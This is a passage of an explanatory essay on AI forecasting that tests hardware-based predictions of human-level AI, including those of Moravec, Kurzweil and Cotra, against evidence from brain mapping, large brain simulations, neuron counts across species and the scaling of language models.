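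Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software developers doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles every year. These estimates support Lanier's position more than Kurzweil's. At these rates, programmers would become about thirty times as productive from 2001 to 2030, when Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI, while hardware would improve by a factor of about 500 million. If human-level AI needed an enormous amount of ordinary programming, it would arrive long after the hardware, so Kurzweil and Moravec each needed a reason to think it didn't need that much.

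### Does computing power set the pace?

In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Moravec claimed that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He based this on the field's history. From about 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers worked on machines that ran roughly a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). The machines got much cheaper but hardly any faster, and AI seemed to make little progress. Then the computers available to roboticists improved a hundredfold in about five years, and robots began doing things that had been impossible, such as driving long distances at speed.

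Chess programmers had access to fast hardware before the 1990s because they could borrow Cray and Control Data supercomputers while the manufacturers were testing them, before the machines went to the nuclear weapons laboratories. Their programs kept improving through the decades when the rest of AI was limited to 1 MIPS. This is probably Moravec's best evidence, since it compares fields that had different hardware in the same period.

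In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected to Moravec's choice of examples, which were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought processor speed limited progress in them. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect progress on those to track hardware.

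Chess programmers lacked only speed. They already had a method, which was to search through possible moves and replies, and a faster computer could search further ahead. For most of what people do, no program that existed in 1998 would have worked even on a computer a million times faster.

Moravec replied that AI's founders had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only conscious reasoning. He said most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the work of acquiring that knowledge. Moravec didn't answer directly. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second, but maintained that computing power was the bottleneck at the time.

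Hanson also asked whose computer determines how fast AI advances. If it was the typical researcher's, then firing most researchers and giving their budgets to the rest should speed up AI. Moravec built a small model to examine this. It assumes that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a workstation that starts at 100 MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase, so a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach that level in year 20, after about twenty doublings. Fewer researchers with bigger computers could have the hardware sooner.

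| Researchers | Computing power for each | Hardware is adequate in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2 workstations' worth | Year 19 |
| 125 | 8 workstations' worth | Year 17 |
| 10 | 100 workstations' worth | Year 14 |

Moravec didn't believe the bottom row. He said ten people could not do enough trial and error in fourteen years, because many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is a large concession, because if the number of experiments matters as well as the hardware, human-level machine intelligence will arrive on the hardware date only if the experiments are finished by then. Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula for how many successful experiments a given number of researchers with given computers would make each year. Without one, he noted, the model could imply that the best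 plan was to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people.

Moravec expected the experiments to be manageable because evolution had produced intelligence with at most 10^18 of them, counting every animal that failed to survive. But at one second of computing per simulated life, a single machine would need about 30 billion years to run that many. His argument therefore relies heavily on his claim that engineers had already made much of the same progress with far fewer attempts.

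His own work also shows that a machine's usable power can fall far short of its specifications. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, roughly twice the 20 MIPS of his desktop computer.

### Copying the program from the brain

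Kurzweil accepted that software was the more controversial half of his forecast. He admitted in *The Singularity* that without it, a computer as powerful as a brain is "just an extremely fast calculator". But he argued that every human brain already contains a working example of the program. He expected neuroscientists to scan the brain, write mathematical models of each region, check these against experiments, and run each region's methods on a computer. By what he called a conservative estimate, they would have a complete map of the brain and models of all its regions within thirty years, or by about 2031.

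Kurzweil's main example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. According to Kurzweil, the software matched the results of subtle hearing experiments, and when Watts connected it to a speech recogniser, it could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil also claimed that the speed, bandwidth and cost-effectiveness of brain scanning were doubling every year. Later in the same reply to Lanier, published on Edge as *One Half an Argument*, he adds that it isn't necessary to copy each neuron, since an algorithm that does the job of a large cluster of neurons often needs much less computing.

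He also argued from the size of the genome that the brain's design was within reach. The human genome takes up about 800 million bytes, but he estimated that removing repetition leaves only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. The brain's 100 trillion connections would take about a million times as much data to describe. He concluded that the genome must specify a fairly simple process that grows a partly random network, which then organises itself through experience.

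The size of the genome puts some limit on how complicated the brain's initial design can be, but a short program isn't necessarily easy to find. There are 2^184,000,000 possible programs of 23 million bytes. Cells also turn the genome into a brain through years of chemistry and growth, so someone who wanted to read the design off the genome would have to understand that process too. If experience supplies most of the information in an adult brain, a machine also needs some equivalent of that experience, which is roughly what AI developers now provide through training.

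Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against the brain-copying plan in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that the software for human-level AI has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely by 2045, arguing that discoveries about the brain come irregularly and show no sign of speeding up exponentially. They also described a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding the brain reveals that the next level is more complicated than expected.

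They think scanning alone would not get around the brake, because a scan shows the brain's parts but doesn't explain how those parts behave. In the article, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* covers, they compare the problem to simulating a bird. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy is not enough to reproduce its flight, because we also have to know how the parts work together.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, which Kurzweil wrote to answer objections such as software being "stuck in the mud". Kurzweil said Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had not responded to the book's arguments. He also repeated the genome argument and gave an example of progress in software. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, about 43 million times faster. Faster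 processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000.

That refutes the idea that software always lags behind hardware. But with planning problems, as with chess, everyone agreed on what counted as a correct answer, and programmers already had a slow method for finding it. McCarthy and Allen were worried about abilities for which nobody had a method at all.

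AI Impacts judges that Allen's article doesn't support its central claims well enough to settle anything. Even if progress is slow and there is far to go, we can't conclude that scientists will miss a particular date without measuring both the speed and the distance. We can now measure some of this, at least for the brain-copying route, because neuroscientists have mapped two complete animal brains of very different sizes.

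### The worm

An adult hermaphrodite of the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published its wiring diagram, which they traced from electron microscope images. The diagram includes about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical connections between cells and 2,000 connections to muscles.

Existing hardware is fast enough to simulate the worm's nervous system. At the 1.2 million FLOP/s that Carlsmith gives for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, the whole system needs about 4×10^8 FLOP/s, and a single V100 can do enough arithmetic for more than 250,000 worms. Even if each neuron needed the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained, the chip could simulate sixteen worms.

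Yet forty years after the wiring diagram, no model reproduces everything the worm does, though several can crawl or swim. One of the most complete, which Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024, combines detailed models of 136 neurons with a simulated body and surroundings, and it moves towards food in a zigzag as real worms do. But the wiring diagram didn't include the strengths of the connections, so the researchers had to adjust them until the simulated neurons were active together in roughly the way that recorded neurons are.

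The worm's wiring diagram leaves out most of what a programmer would want to know. It shows where two neurons touch and roughly how large the contact is, but not how strongly one neuron affects the other, or even whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. It also omits each cell's electrical properties and how connections change when the worm learns.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from what models based on the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also influence each other by releasing small proteins, neuropeptides. These drift to cells that the releasing neuron isn't wired to, and sometimes take effect in under a second.

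Carlsmith may well be right to leave drifting chemical signals out of his estimate of the computing power needed. But a signal that takes little computing power to simulate can still be very hard to discover, and a programmer who leaves it out gets the wrong behaviour however fast the computer is.

### The fruit fly

Research on the fruit fly has been more encouraging for brain-copying than research on the worm. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult female fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Researchers had already used images of the brain to predict which chemical each neuron releases, and that chemical usually indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets.

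Shiu and colleagues turned this into a working model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They treated every neuron as the same simple device, which adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. The strength of a connection depended only on its number of synapses and on whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding, including the ones that extend the fly's mouthparts. It had similar success with the circuit for cleaning the antennae. These results are impressive for a model with so little biology, and they suggest that we can learn more from wiring than the example of the worm implies.

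Still, these are short paths from a sense to a movement. The model neurons don't learn, and unlike neurons in a living brain, they are silent unless someone stimulates them. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a version connected to a simulated body that walked, cleaned itself and fed. Separate control programs turned the activity of a few of the brain's output neurons into leg movements, so the walking doesn't show that the brain model can coordinate leg movements.

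In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of 64 types of neuron that help the fly see motion. They trained it to detect motion in videos, letting training set the unmeasured properties of the cells and synapses. The resulting activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, so training can fill in some of what a scan misses. But the researchers already knew what this circuit was for, and nobody can specify such a task for most of the human brain.

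The two animals also give a rough measure of how quickly mapping has progressed. The number of neurons mapped rose from 302 in 1986 to 139,255 in 2024, a 461-fold increase, or a doubling every 4.3 years. At that rate, a map of 86 billion neurons would arrive in about 2107. If the number had doubled every year from 2001, the rate Kurzweil gave for scanning, the 2024 map would have covered 2.5 billion neurons, about 18,000 times as many as it did.

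Two data points are a poor basis for a trend, and Kurzweil was talking about scanning in general, which includes methods that don't trace connections. Better automation could make mapping much faster, and much of the recent progress came from using AI to trace neurons through the images. The MICrONS consortium has mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about half a billion synapses. But Kurzweil's thirty-year forecast for the whole human brain has only about five years left, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

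### Simulations as large as a brain

Other researchers simulated networks with as many neurons as a large brain before anyone knew how to connect the neurons. If matching the neuron count were enough for intelligence, these simulations should show some sign of it.

Eugene Izhikevich ran one of the first simulations the size of a human brain in 2005, with 100 billion simple spiking neurons and a quadrillion (10^15) synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The network produced rhythms that resemble brain waves, but nothing recognizable as thought.

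In November 2009, IBM researchers led by Dharmendra Modha caused a public row by announcing a much smaller simulation, with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, which they said exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called the announcement a hoax. He objected that IBM had treated each neuron as a single point, with none of the branches or membrane chemistry of a real one, and that the result was not even close to the complexity of an ant's brain. IBM's claim was accurate about the numbers and misleading only to people who thought that a cat's number of neurons implied something like a cat. Forecasters make the same mistake when they treat the neuron count as sufficient.

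The table lists some of the largest simulations since then. The slowdown is the time the computer needed for each second of simulated activity.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model of a neuron | Slowdown | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Simple, as on its TrueNorth chip | About 1,500 times | Spiking activity |
| K computer, Japan, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | Single point | 2,400 times | Spiking activity in a randomly connected network |
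| Fudan University, China, 2024 | 86 billion | 48 trillion | Single point | Around 100 times | Activity resembling brain scans, and responses in a visual task |
| Fugaku, Japan, 2025 | About 9 million | 26 billion | Detailed, with branches | About 32 times | Spiking activity in a model of the mouse cortex |

IBM's 2012 network had six times as many neurons as a human brain and about as many synapses as the low estimate for a human brain. IBM said it was not a realistic simulation of a brain. In late 2025, researchers at Jülich in Germany reported that their software could scale to about 20 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion connections on the JUPITER supercomputer, roughly the size of the human cortex. The result shows how large a network the software and machine can handle, but nobody has a wiring diagram of a human cortex to run on them.

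Adding biological detail hasn't produced ability either. The Fugaku simulation has the branched neurons that Markram said IBM's simulation lacked. The Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, helped to build it and supplied much of the biological data. The simulation is useful for studying how activity spreads through the cortex, but it does not see, remember or decide.

Spaun, a 2012 model by Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo, has 2.5 million simulated neurons. That is less than 1/600 as many as IBM's 2009 simulation had, but Spaun can do much more. It can recognise handwritten digits, remember a list of them, complete simple patterns and write its answers with a simulated arm. It can do these tasks because its designers first worked out a method for each one and then calculated the connection strengths needed to carry it out.

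These results refute the claim that matching the brain's neuron or synapse count is enough to produce intelligence. SoftBank's slides came close to making that claim. Moravec and Kurzweil did not, but the results raise a narrower problem for them. Work on the worm shows that copying a brain can stall for decades, even with far more computing power than it needs, because the necessary measurements are missing. Faster chips help process brain images, but they don't by themselves measure how strong a synapse is.

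The large simulations support Moravec's claim that hardware limits progress. The K computer simulated only one second of activity, which is too short for any brain to show much ability. A large network with a good learning rule might become intelligent after twenty simulated years of experience, but simulating them would take 48,000 years at the K computer's speed and about 2,000 years at the Fudan simulation's speed. Researchers can't find a learning rule by trial and error if each trial takes that long. They need either much faster machines or networks simple enough to train on the machines they have, and AI developers chose simpler networks.

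## Whether more neurons or connections mean more ability

The hardware forecasts assume that ability depends on size, so a machine with as many parts as a human brain should be able to do about as much. Brain simulations are a poor test of this because nobody trained them to do anything. Animal brains and trained neural networks are a better test, since both vary widely in size and we can observe what the animals and networks can do.

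### The elephant's extra neurons

The African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) dissolved the brain of one adult male, counted the cell nuclei, and found 257 billion neurons. The same method gave 86 billion for humans.

The elephant has 251 billion neurons in its cerebellum. Its cerebral cortex weighs more than twice as much as ours but has only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. The researchers concluded that human ability is related to the number of neurons in the cortex, not the number in the whole brain.

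This is plausible, but they settled on it after seeing the count. They had earlier proposed adding the cortex and cerebellum together, and by that measure the elephant has three times as many neurons as a person. They suggest that the elephant's cerebellum has so many because it handles the trunk, or the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate. It has about 45 neurons for each one in the cortex, compared with an average of about four in other mammals. Forecasters have mostly not distinguished the cortex from the rest of the brain. Kurzweil's 100 billion neurons, for instance, are a total for the whole brain.

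### A dispute about whales

Evidence from whales and dolphins could also refute the cortical version. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that ten long-finned pilot whales, a large kind of dolphin, had an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which is most of the cerebral cortex. They reported that this was almost twice the human number, and argued that the number of cortical neurons therefore can't explain why people are cleverer than whales.

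Mortensen and colleagues used stereology, which means counting cells under a microscope in small tissue samples and scaling up the count. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) instead dissolved half of a whale's brain. They estimated 3.2 billion cortical neurons for the whole brain, whereas a 2007 stereological study of the same species found 12.8 billion. They use the pattern in related animals to predict about 3 billion for a pilot whale, a twelfth of the number Mortensen and colleagues reported.

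Small samples can't fully explain the disagreement, though Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame them. The 2007 study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, and Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198, so each neuron they counted represented about 190 million. But counting 200 cells produces a random error of only about 7% if the sampled spots are typical, and these estimates differ fourfold or more. Untypical spots don't explain the gap either, because the densest block of grey matter in the dissolved minke whale brain had 4,500 neurons per milligram, while the 2007 total implies an average of about 11,000. One of the two methods must be misidentifying or losing neurons.

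The lower figure seems more likely, because it matches the group's earlier prediction from whales' hoofed relatives and because the two methods roughly agree on the number of other cells. But it comes from a single animal. If whales have 3 billion cortical neurons, they fall between monkeys and great apes, but if a pilot whale has 37 billion, it has more than twice as many as a person, and the cortical count is no better a guide to intelligence than the total count.

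Even a reliable neuron count might not settle how whales compare with primates, because a whale neuron may do less than a monkey neuron. Neurons in the minke whale's cortex have shorter branches and fewer dendritic spines than those in a giraffe's, and all of the whale's cortical neurons contain a protein that may help to produce heat.

### Birds, bees and the case for counting

The best evidence that more neurons mean more ability comes from birds. In 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of parrots and songbirds, which include crows and ravens. According to *Bird brains*, these birds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A larger share of their neurons is also in the pallium, the bird's counterpart of the cerebral cortex. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* gives 1.6 pallial neurons for each cerebellar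 neuron in parrots, compared with 0.26 in mammals.

The table combines the bird counts with the mammal counts that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues collected.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex or pallium | Per gram of brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,400–4,600 g | 5.6 billion | 1.2 million |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 1.2 million |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | 11 million |
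| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion | 2.4 million |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion | 14 million |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion | 18 million |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion | 90 million |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion | 86 million |

Ranked by brain mass, elephants and whales come above humans, and ravens come near the bottom. Biologists have tried to correct this with the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. Humans come first on that measure, but elephants score about the same as squirrels, and capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, whose behaviour is more flexible. Herculano-Houzel, in *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!*, argues that the absolute number of cortical neurons is the best predictor of differences between species. By that count, humans come first, and crows and large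 parrots are level with macaques, which have similar abilities but far bigger brains.

The link between neuron count and ability has exceptions. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that young ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most of a set of tests designed for primates, although a raven has about a fifth as many of the relevant neurons as a chimpanzee. Going by neuron count, a giraffe should also be about as clever as a rhesus monkey. That might be true, but nobody has tested giraffes nearly as thoroughly as rhesus monkeys.

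Insects are a bigger problem for the idea that more neurons mean more ability. According to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a worker honeybee has about 810,000 neurons in its brain, and more than half process vision. Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter* covers a review by Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven of experiments in which bees counted, sorted pictures into categories and learned what "same" and "different" mean. One species of tiny wasp can fly, mate and find hosts for its eggs although only 215 of its brain neurons still have a nucleus. If a few hundred thousand neurons are enough to learn "same" and "different", we can't learn much from those abilities about what the billions of additional neurons in larger brains do.

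The number of connections, the distance between neurons and the speed of signals between them also matter, according to *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number*, which uses neuron number partly because it is the easiest to measure. The correlation between neuron number and ability is also noisy, and it weakens as researchers include more distantly related animals, presumably because their brains are wired differently. This is a reason to doubt that the pattern extends to computers, which differ from a mammal's brain more than any bird's or insect's brain does.

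### Differences between people

People with bigger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. The first study to measure this with brain scans reported a correlation of 0.51, but most later studies found much weaker correlations. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies covering more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. When they varied which studies to include and how to weight them, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a correlation of 0.28 from a single British sample of 18,426 people.

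A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. An increase of one standard deviation in brain volume is associated with an average of 3.6 more IQ points. If we pick two people at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher score about 58% of the time.

This evidence is about brain volume, not neuron count. Men have larger brains than women on average, with little or no difference in average intelligence. The studies behind *The uniqueness of the human brain* found that the number of cortical neurons can differ twofold between people, but researchers can only count them after death, so we don't have thousands of people with both a neuron count and an intelligence test score.

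Herculano-Houzel thinks a weak correlation within a species doesn't count against a strong one between species. People's brains differ much less from one another than from a mouse's, so the effect of size is harder to detect among people. Experience also shapes what a brain can do, so two people with the same number of neurons can have very different abilities. Artificial networks are an extreme case, because an untrained network can't do anything useful and training doesn't change its number of units.

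### Units or parameters?

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 96 layers. Each contains a feed-forward network with 49,152 hidden units, so the total is

$$96\times49{,}152\approx4.7\ \text{million units}$$

That puts GPT-3's neuron count between those of a honeybee and a frog, which has about 16 million neurons. But GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 3,500 times as many as the fruit fly has synapses. If a mouse's whole brain had synapses as densely packed as those in the cubic millimetre of cortex that the MICrONS consortium mapped, it would have about 200 billion, so GPT-3 has roughly as many connections as a mouse.

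Comparing neurons gives a different result from comparing connections because artificial units have a lot of connections. Each hidden unit in GPT-3 takes input from 12,288 numbers and sends output to another 12,288. That makes about 24,600 connections per unit, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for a typical human neuron.

Newer models make the comparison harder still. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and published its full configuration. All but one of its 61 layers contain 385 small networks called experts, each with 2,048 hidden units. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model uses one expert that is always on and picks eight of the other 384. The remaining layer is an ordinary one with 18,432 units. This gives

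$$60\times385\times2{,}048+18{,}432\approx47\ \text{million units}$$

but only about 1.1 million of them are active for any one token.

| Network or brain | Units or neurons | Parameters or synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,000 | 50 million |
| GPT-3 | 4.7 million | 175 billion |
| Kimi K2, active for one token | 1.1 million | 32 billion |
| Kimi K2, all experts | 47 million | 1.04 trillion |
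| Mouse | 71 million | Roughly 200 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion |

Kimi K2 is far more capable than GPT-3, though for each token it uses about a quarter as many units and less than a fifth as many parameters. GPT-3 could add two five-digit numbers correctly about one time in ten, while Kimi K2 solved about half the problems on the 2025 AIME, a difficult exam for American high-school students who are strong in mathematics. Ranking the two models by active size would put them in the wrong order. Total size gives the right order, but we can't tell from that how much of the improvement came from size.

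### A trillion parameters and a hundred trillion synapses

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so we can compare size with ability only for models from more open developers. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at each step. Its total parameter count is about 1% of the lowest usual estimate of the number of synapses in the brain and 0.1% of the highest.

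DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, has even fewer parameters, under 700 billion, yet it can do some mathematics that almost nobody can. DeepSeek reported that it solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of neural networks, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and large language models have at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that these models might have a better way of learning than we do. If he is right, a machine needs far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

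One objection to equating parameters with synapses is that a synapse keeps changing with use, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so one parameter may not be enough to do a synapse's job. A single neuron can also do work that would take many units in an artificial network. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) reports that one hidden unit was enough to imitate the simplest standard model of a neuron, but the detailed model of a cortical cell that Beniaguev and colleagues studied took hundreds. Both differences suggest that matching the brain would take more parameters than it has synapses. But a computer can apply the same parameters to every word of a text, whereas the brain needs separate synapses to detect an edge in each part of the visual field. In that respect, the synapse count overstates how many parameters a machine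 would need.

Speed also narrows the gap between models and the brain. A model that uses 49 billion parameters per token and produces fifty tokens a second uses 2.5×10^12 parameters a second. The brain's synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second, which is 4 to 400 times as many, while the gap in size is about 100 to 1,000 times.

Another reply is that these models' greater knowledge comes from training on more text. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, less than one hundred-thousandth as many. Hinton himself pointed out in 2014 that the brain has about 10^14 synapses and a person lives for only about 10^9 seconds, or about 100,000 synapses for each second of experience. Kimi K2 had about fifteen tokens of text for each parameter. So evolution may have given us many synapses to make the most of limited experience,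 while AI developers may have used fewer parameters and more text because text is plentiful and parameters are expensive. On this view, neither way of learning is simply better.

Factual knowledge is also where language models compare best with people. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult remembers about a billion bits. That is one bit for every 100,000 synapses, so most of our synapses must do something other than store facts. Many presumably help us see and move.

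The abilities of large AI models are uneven. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. That September the researcher Alek Safar published ClockBench, which tests whether a model can read the time from a picture of a clock. People got 89% right, while the best model, another version of Gemini, got 13%. Robots controlled by large networks still handle unfamiliar objects much less reliably than people do. A single measure of size can't predict this unevenness, because the same network is better than most people at one task and worse than a child at another.

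### Why developers stopped relying on size

Until about 2022, AI developers made their language models better mainly by making them bigger. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published formulas suggesting that developers with more computing power should use most of it to add parameters and only a little to train on more text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, and in 2021 Google's DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on a similar number.

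DeepMind then tested the advice by training over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Hoffmann and colleagues, who published the results in 2022, fitted the equation

$$L = 1.69+\frac{406}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here L measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that no model can avoid, the middle term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the last is the cost of having too little text. For Gopher the middle term comes to 0.05 and the last to 0.25. Gopher was already big enough, and what it lacked was text. (Epoch AI later found mistakes in the fit, but on its corrected version the shortage of text still costs Gopher more than twice as much as the shortage of parameters.)

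To check this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much computing power as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on almost every test. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb, but developers soon went well past it because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a larger one. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

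Developers also found that they could improve a model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had trained a model with 671 billion parameters to solve problems by trial and error, rewarding it when the final answer was correct. The model learned to write much longer chains of reasoning, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%, still with the same number of parameters.

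In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, which got 36.7% on the same exam. OpenAI's o3-mini, a much cheaper model that reasons at length before answering, got 87.3%.

Size still matters, though, because this kind of training seems to work better on bigger models. When DeepSeek applied the same training to a model with 32 billion parameters, the score reached only 47%. But a forecaster can no longer infer much about what a model can do from its parameter count alone, which was already a poor guide when developers were training their biggest models on too little text.

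### The forecast for the 2050s

The deep-learning textbook's prediction that networks would reach the size of the brain in the 2050s at the earliest has held up surprisingly well so far, judged by the number of units. If networks had about a million units in 2015 and doubled every 2.4 years, they would have had 4.2 million in 2020 and 18 million in 2025. GPT-3 has 4.7 million, and Kimi K2 has 47 million, putting it about three years ahead of schedule. At the same rate, networks would grow from Kimi K2's size to 100 billion units in about 2052.

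However, this depends on how neurons are counted. The textbook's chart includes AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, which has about 650,000 neurons according to its creators. They counted a unit once for every position in the image where the network applies it. If each unit is counted only once, AlexNet has about 10,600. A language model likewise applies its units at every token in its input. Counted AlexNet's way, GPT-3 has almost 10 billion units when its input is full, and Kimi K2, which can take in about 131,000 tokens, has nearly 150 billion. That is more than the number of neurons in the human brain, so by this count networks reached the threshold in 2025, about thirty years early.

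The threshold has failed as a guide to ability on either count. The textbook pointed out that the networks of its day were smaller than a frog's nervous system. It never claimed that a network with 100 billion units would match a person, but a reader could easily have concluded that human-level performance at anything difficult was decades away. DeepSeekMath-V2 can do Olympiad mathematics with about 31 million units, not counting repeats, which is less than half the number of neurons in a mouse.

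## From brain size to the cost of training

AI developers create their systems by training neural networks, which takes far more computation than running them afterward. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, revised the old forecast to focus on the computation needed for training. Her 169-page report, Bio Anchors for short, estimates when someone will be able to afford to train a network about as powerful as a human brain.

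Cotra's report forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the report in *Biological Anchors* (2022), thinks such a change would probably require a system about as smart as a person.

### Six anchors

Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. After comparing natural systems with engineered ones, and AI systems with animals of similar computing power, she assumed that an AI would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP/s. At about 10 FLOP per parameter, such an AI would have about 10^15 parameters, several thousand times as many as GPT-3.

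Cotra then used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a network of that size. The amount depends on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance, a delay she called the horizon. Alexander contrasts playing a slot machine, which pays out in a second, with starting a company, which can take ten years to succeed or fail. Cotra didn't claim to know which horizon human-level AI requires, so she used three, of roughly minutes, hours and years. The shortest requires 10^30 FLOP, and each longer one requires a thousand times as much as the one before.

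Her other three anchors come from the ways biology produced intelligence. One is the computation a human brain does while growing up. Another is the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history:

$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\times10^{20}\ \text{animals alive at a time}\times10^{5}\ \text{FLOP/s each}=10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This calculation treats every animal as a nematode worm, because worms are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. The 10^5 is another conversion factor. Replacing it with the 4×10^8 FLOP/s or so needed for a detailed simulation of the worm *C. elegans* would raise the anchor to 4×10^44.

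The last anchor treats the human genome's 7.5×10^8 bytes as the parameters of a network with a very long horizon. Alexander found it especially odd because the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours.

The table gives the weight Cotra put on each anchor. For scale, the last column shows how long the Colossus 2 data centre would take if it ran nonstop at 10^21 FLOP/s.

| Anchor | Training compute | Weight | Time on Colossus 2 |
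|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 FLOP | 5% | 17 minutes |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^30 | 20% | 32 years |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 30% | 32,000 years |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 32,000 years |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^36 | 15% | 32 million years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 3 trillion years |

The weights add up to 90%. The remaining 10% is for the possibility that none of the six is right.

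### What someone can afford

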